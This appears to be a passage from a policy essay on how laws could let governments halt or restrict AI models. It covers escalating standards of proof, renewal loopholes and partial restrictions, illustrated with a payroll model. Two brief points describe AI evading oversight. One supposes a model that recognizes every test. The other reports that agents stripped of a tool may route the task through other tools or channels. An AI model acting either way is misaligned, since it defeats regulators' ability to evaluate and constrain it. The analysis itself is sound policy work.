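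ARI takes a more cautious approach when the government and a developer dispute whether a safeguard is adequate. Development or deployment stops until they resolve the dispute. This gives developers a strong reason to settle quickly. But an official could prolong a halt by continuing to disagree, so the rule needs a deadline and an outside judge.

### A standard that rises

A second approach lets the government act quickly on weak evidence but requires stronger evidence as the halt goes on. ARI would let senior officials halt a model immediately for 72 hours. The order would then lapse unless the government had asked a court to extend it, in which case it would stay in force while the court decided, but only for a fixed period. To grant the extension, the court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm.

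The phrase "substantial evidence" could undermine the design. If a judge gave it its usual meaning in judicial review, the government would need little more evidence than it had on the first day. The statute should explicitly set a higher standard. For the payroll model, it might allow a three-day halt on adequate evidence of a material risk, a 45-day halt on a preponderance of the evidence for the same risk, and a longer halt only if the model is probably dangerous. At 17%, the model could stay off the market for 45 days and would then return unless the rerun went badly.

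Officials can get around time limits by issuing a new order. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the halt because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling because the injunction covered only the original order. To prevent this, Perez would require officials to show again that the halt is necessary each time they renew it. Every order would also have to specify the conditions for resuming and who can certify that the developer has met them.

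Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the secretary of homeland security order a model's shutdown after a defined incident. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The bill provides a fast review but no time limit, while ARI's design has time limits but leaves the speed of the court's review vague.

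Developers can also exploit a rising standard by delaying access until the government runs out of time. The standard should therefore stop rising while a developer withholds the model or its logs. The problem is harder when nobody is at fault and the evidence doesn't improve, for example because the model recognizes every test. The government would then have to release a model it still considers a 17% risk. That is tolerable for a model used for payroll, but not for one that might kill thousands of people. For the gravest harms, a statute could keep the probability of harm that the government must prove low and raise only the certainty required, for example by requiring clear and convincing evidence of a 2% chance of catastrophe.

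### Less proof for a partial restriction

A regulator can also restrict a model's use on less proof than it requires for withdrawal. The table uses the earlier assumptions about a 45-day halt, under which each wrong decision causes a loss of 100 units over two years. It also assumes that a restriction, such as having accountants check every payment, removes a tenth of a safe model's benefits and three-quarters of the loss from a dangerous one.

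| Choice for the first 45 days | If dangerous | If safe | At p = 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave on the market and test | 15.4 | 9.4 | 10.4 |
| Restrict and test | 10.9 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| Halt and test | 9.4 | 15.4 | 14.4 |

Restricting the model while testing it is the best choice when the probability of danger is between about 12% and 78%. At 17%, it is only slightly better than leaving the model alone, so a more burdensome restriction would not be worthwhile. A full halt is clearly worse in this example, though it would look better if the model could do lasting damage within days.

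Regulators of self-driving cars have sometimes halted deployment and sometimes let it continue with added safeguards. California suspended the permits of Cruise's driverless taxis after one of them dragged a pedestrian. When the federal safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over a steering feature, the cars stayed on the road and received a software update that added warnings and restrictions.

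Restrictions are less reliable for AI agents, which can sometimes work around them. Perez notes that when an agent loses access to one tool, it may retry, use another tool, or send the task through a different channel. A developer might also agree to a restriction that looks strict but changes little, so someone outside the company has to test whether it works. For the payroll model, the regulator could plant incorrect payments and see whether the accountants catch them.

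Officials can evade the higher standard of proof for a halt by calling it a restriction. The Commerce Department's June order formally restricted only foreign nationals, but it amounted to a full halt. The standard of proof should therefore depend on what an order does in practice. If the developer shows that it cannot comply without withdrawing the model, the government should have to meet the higher standard or write a narrower order.
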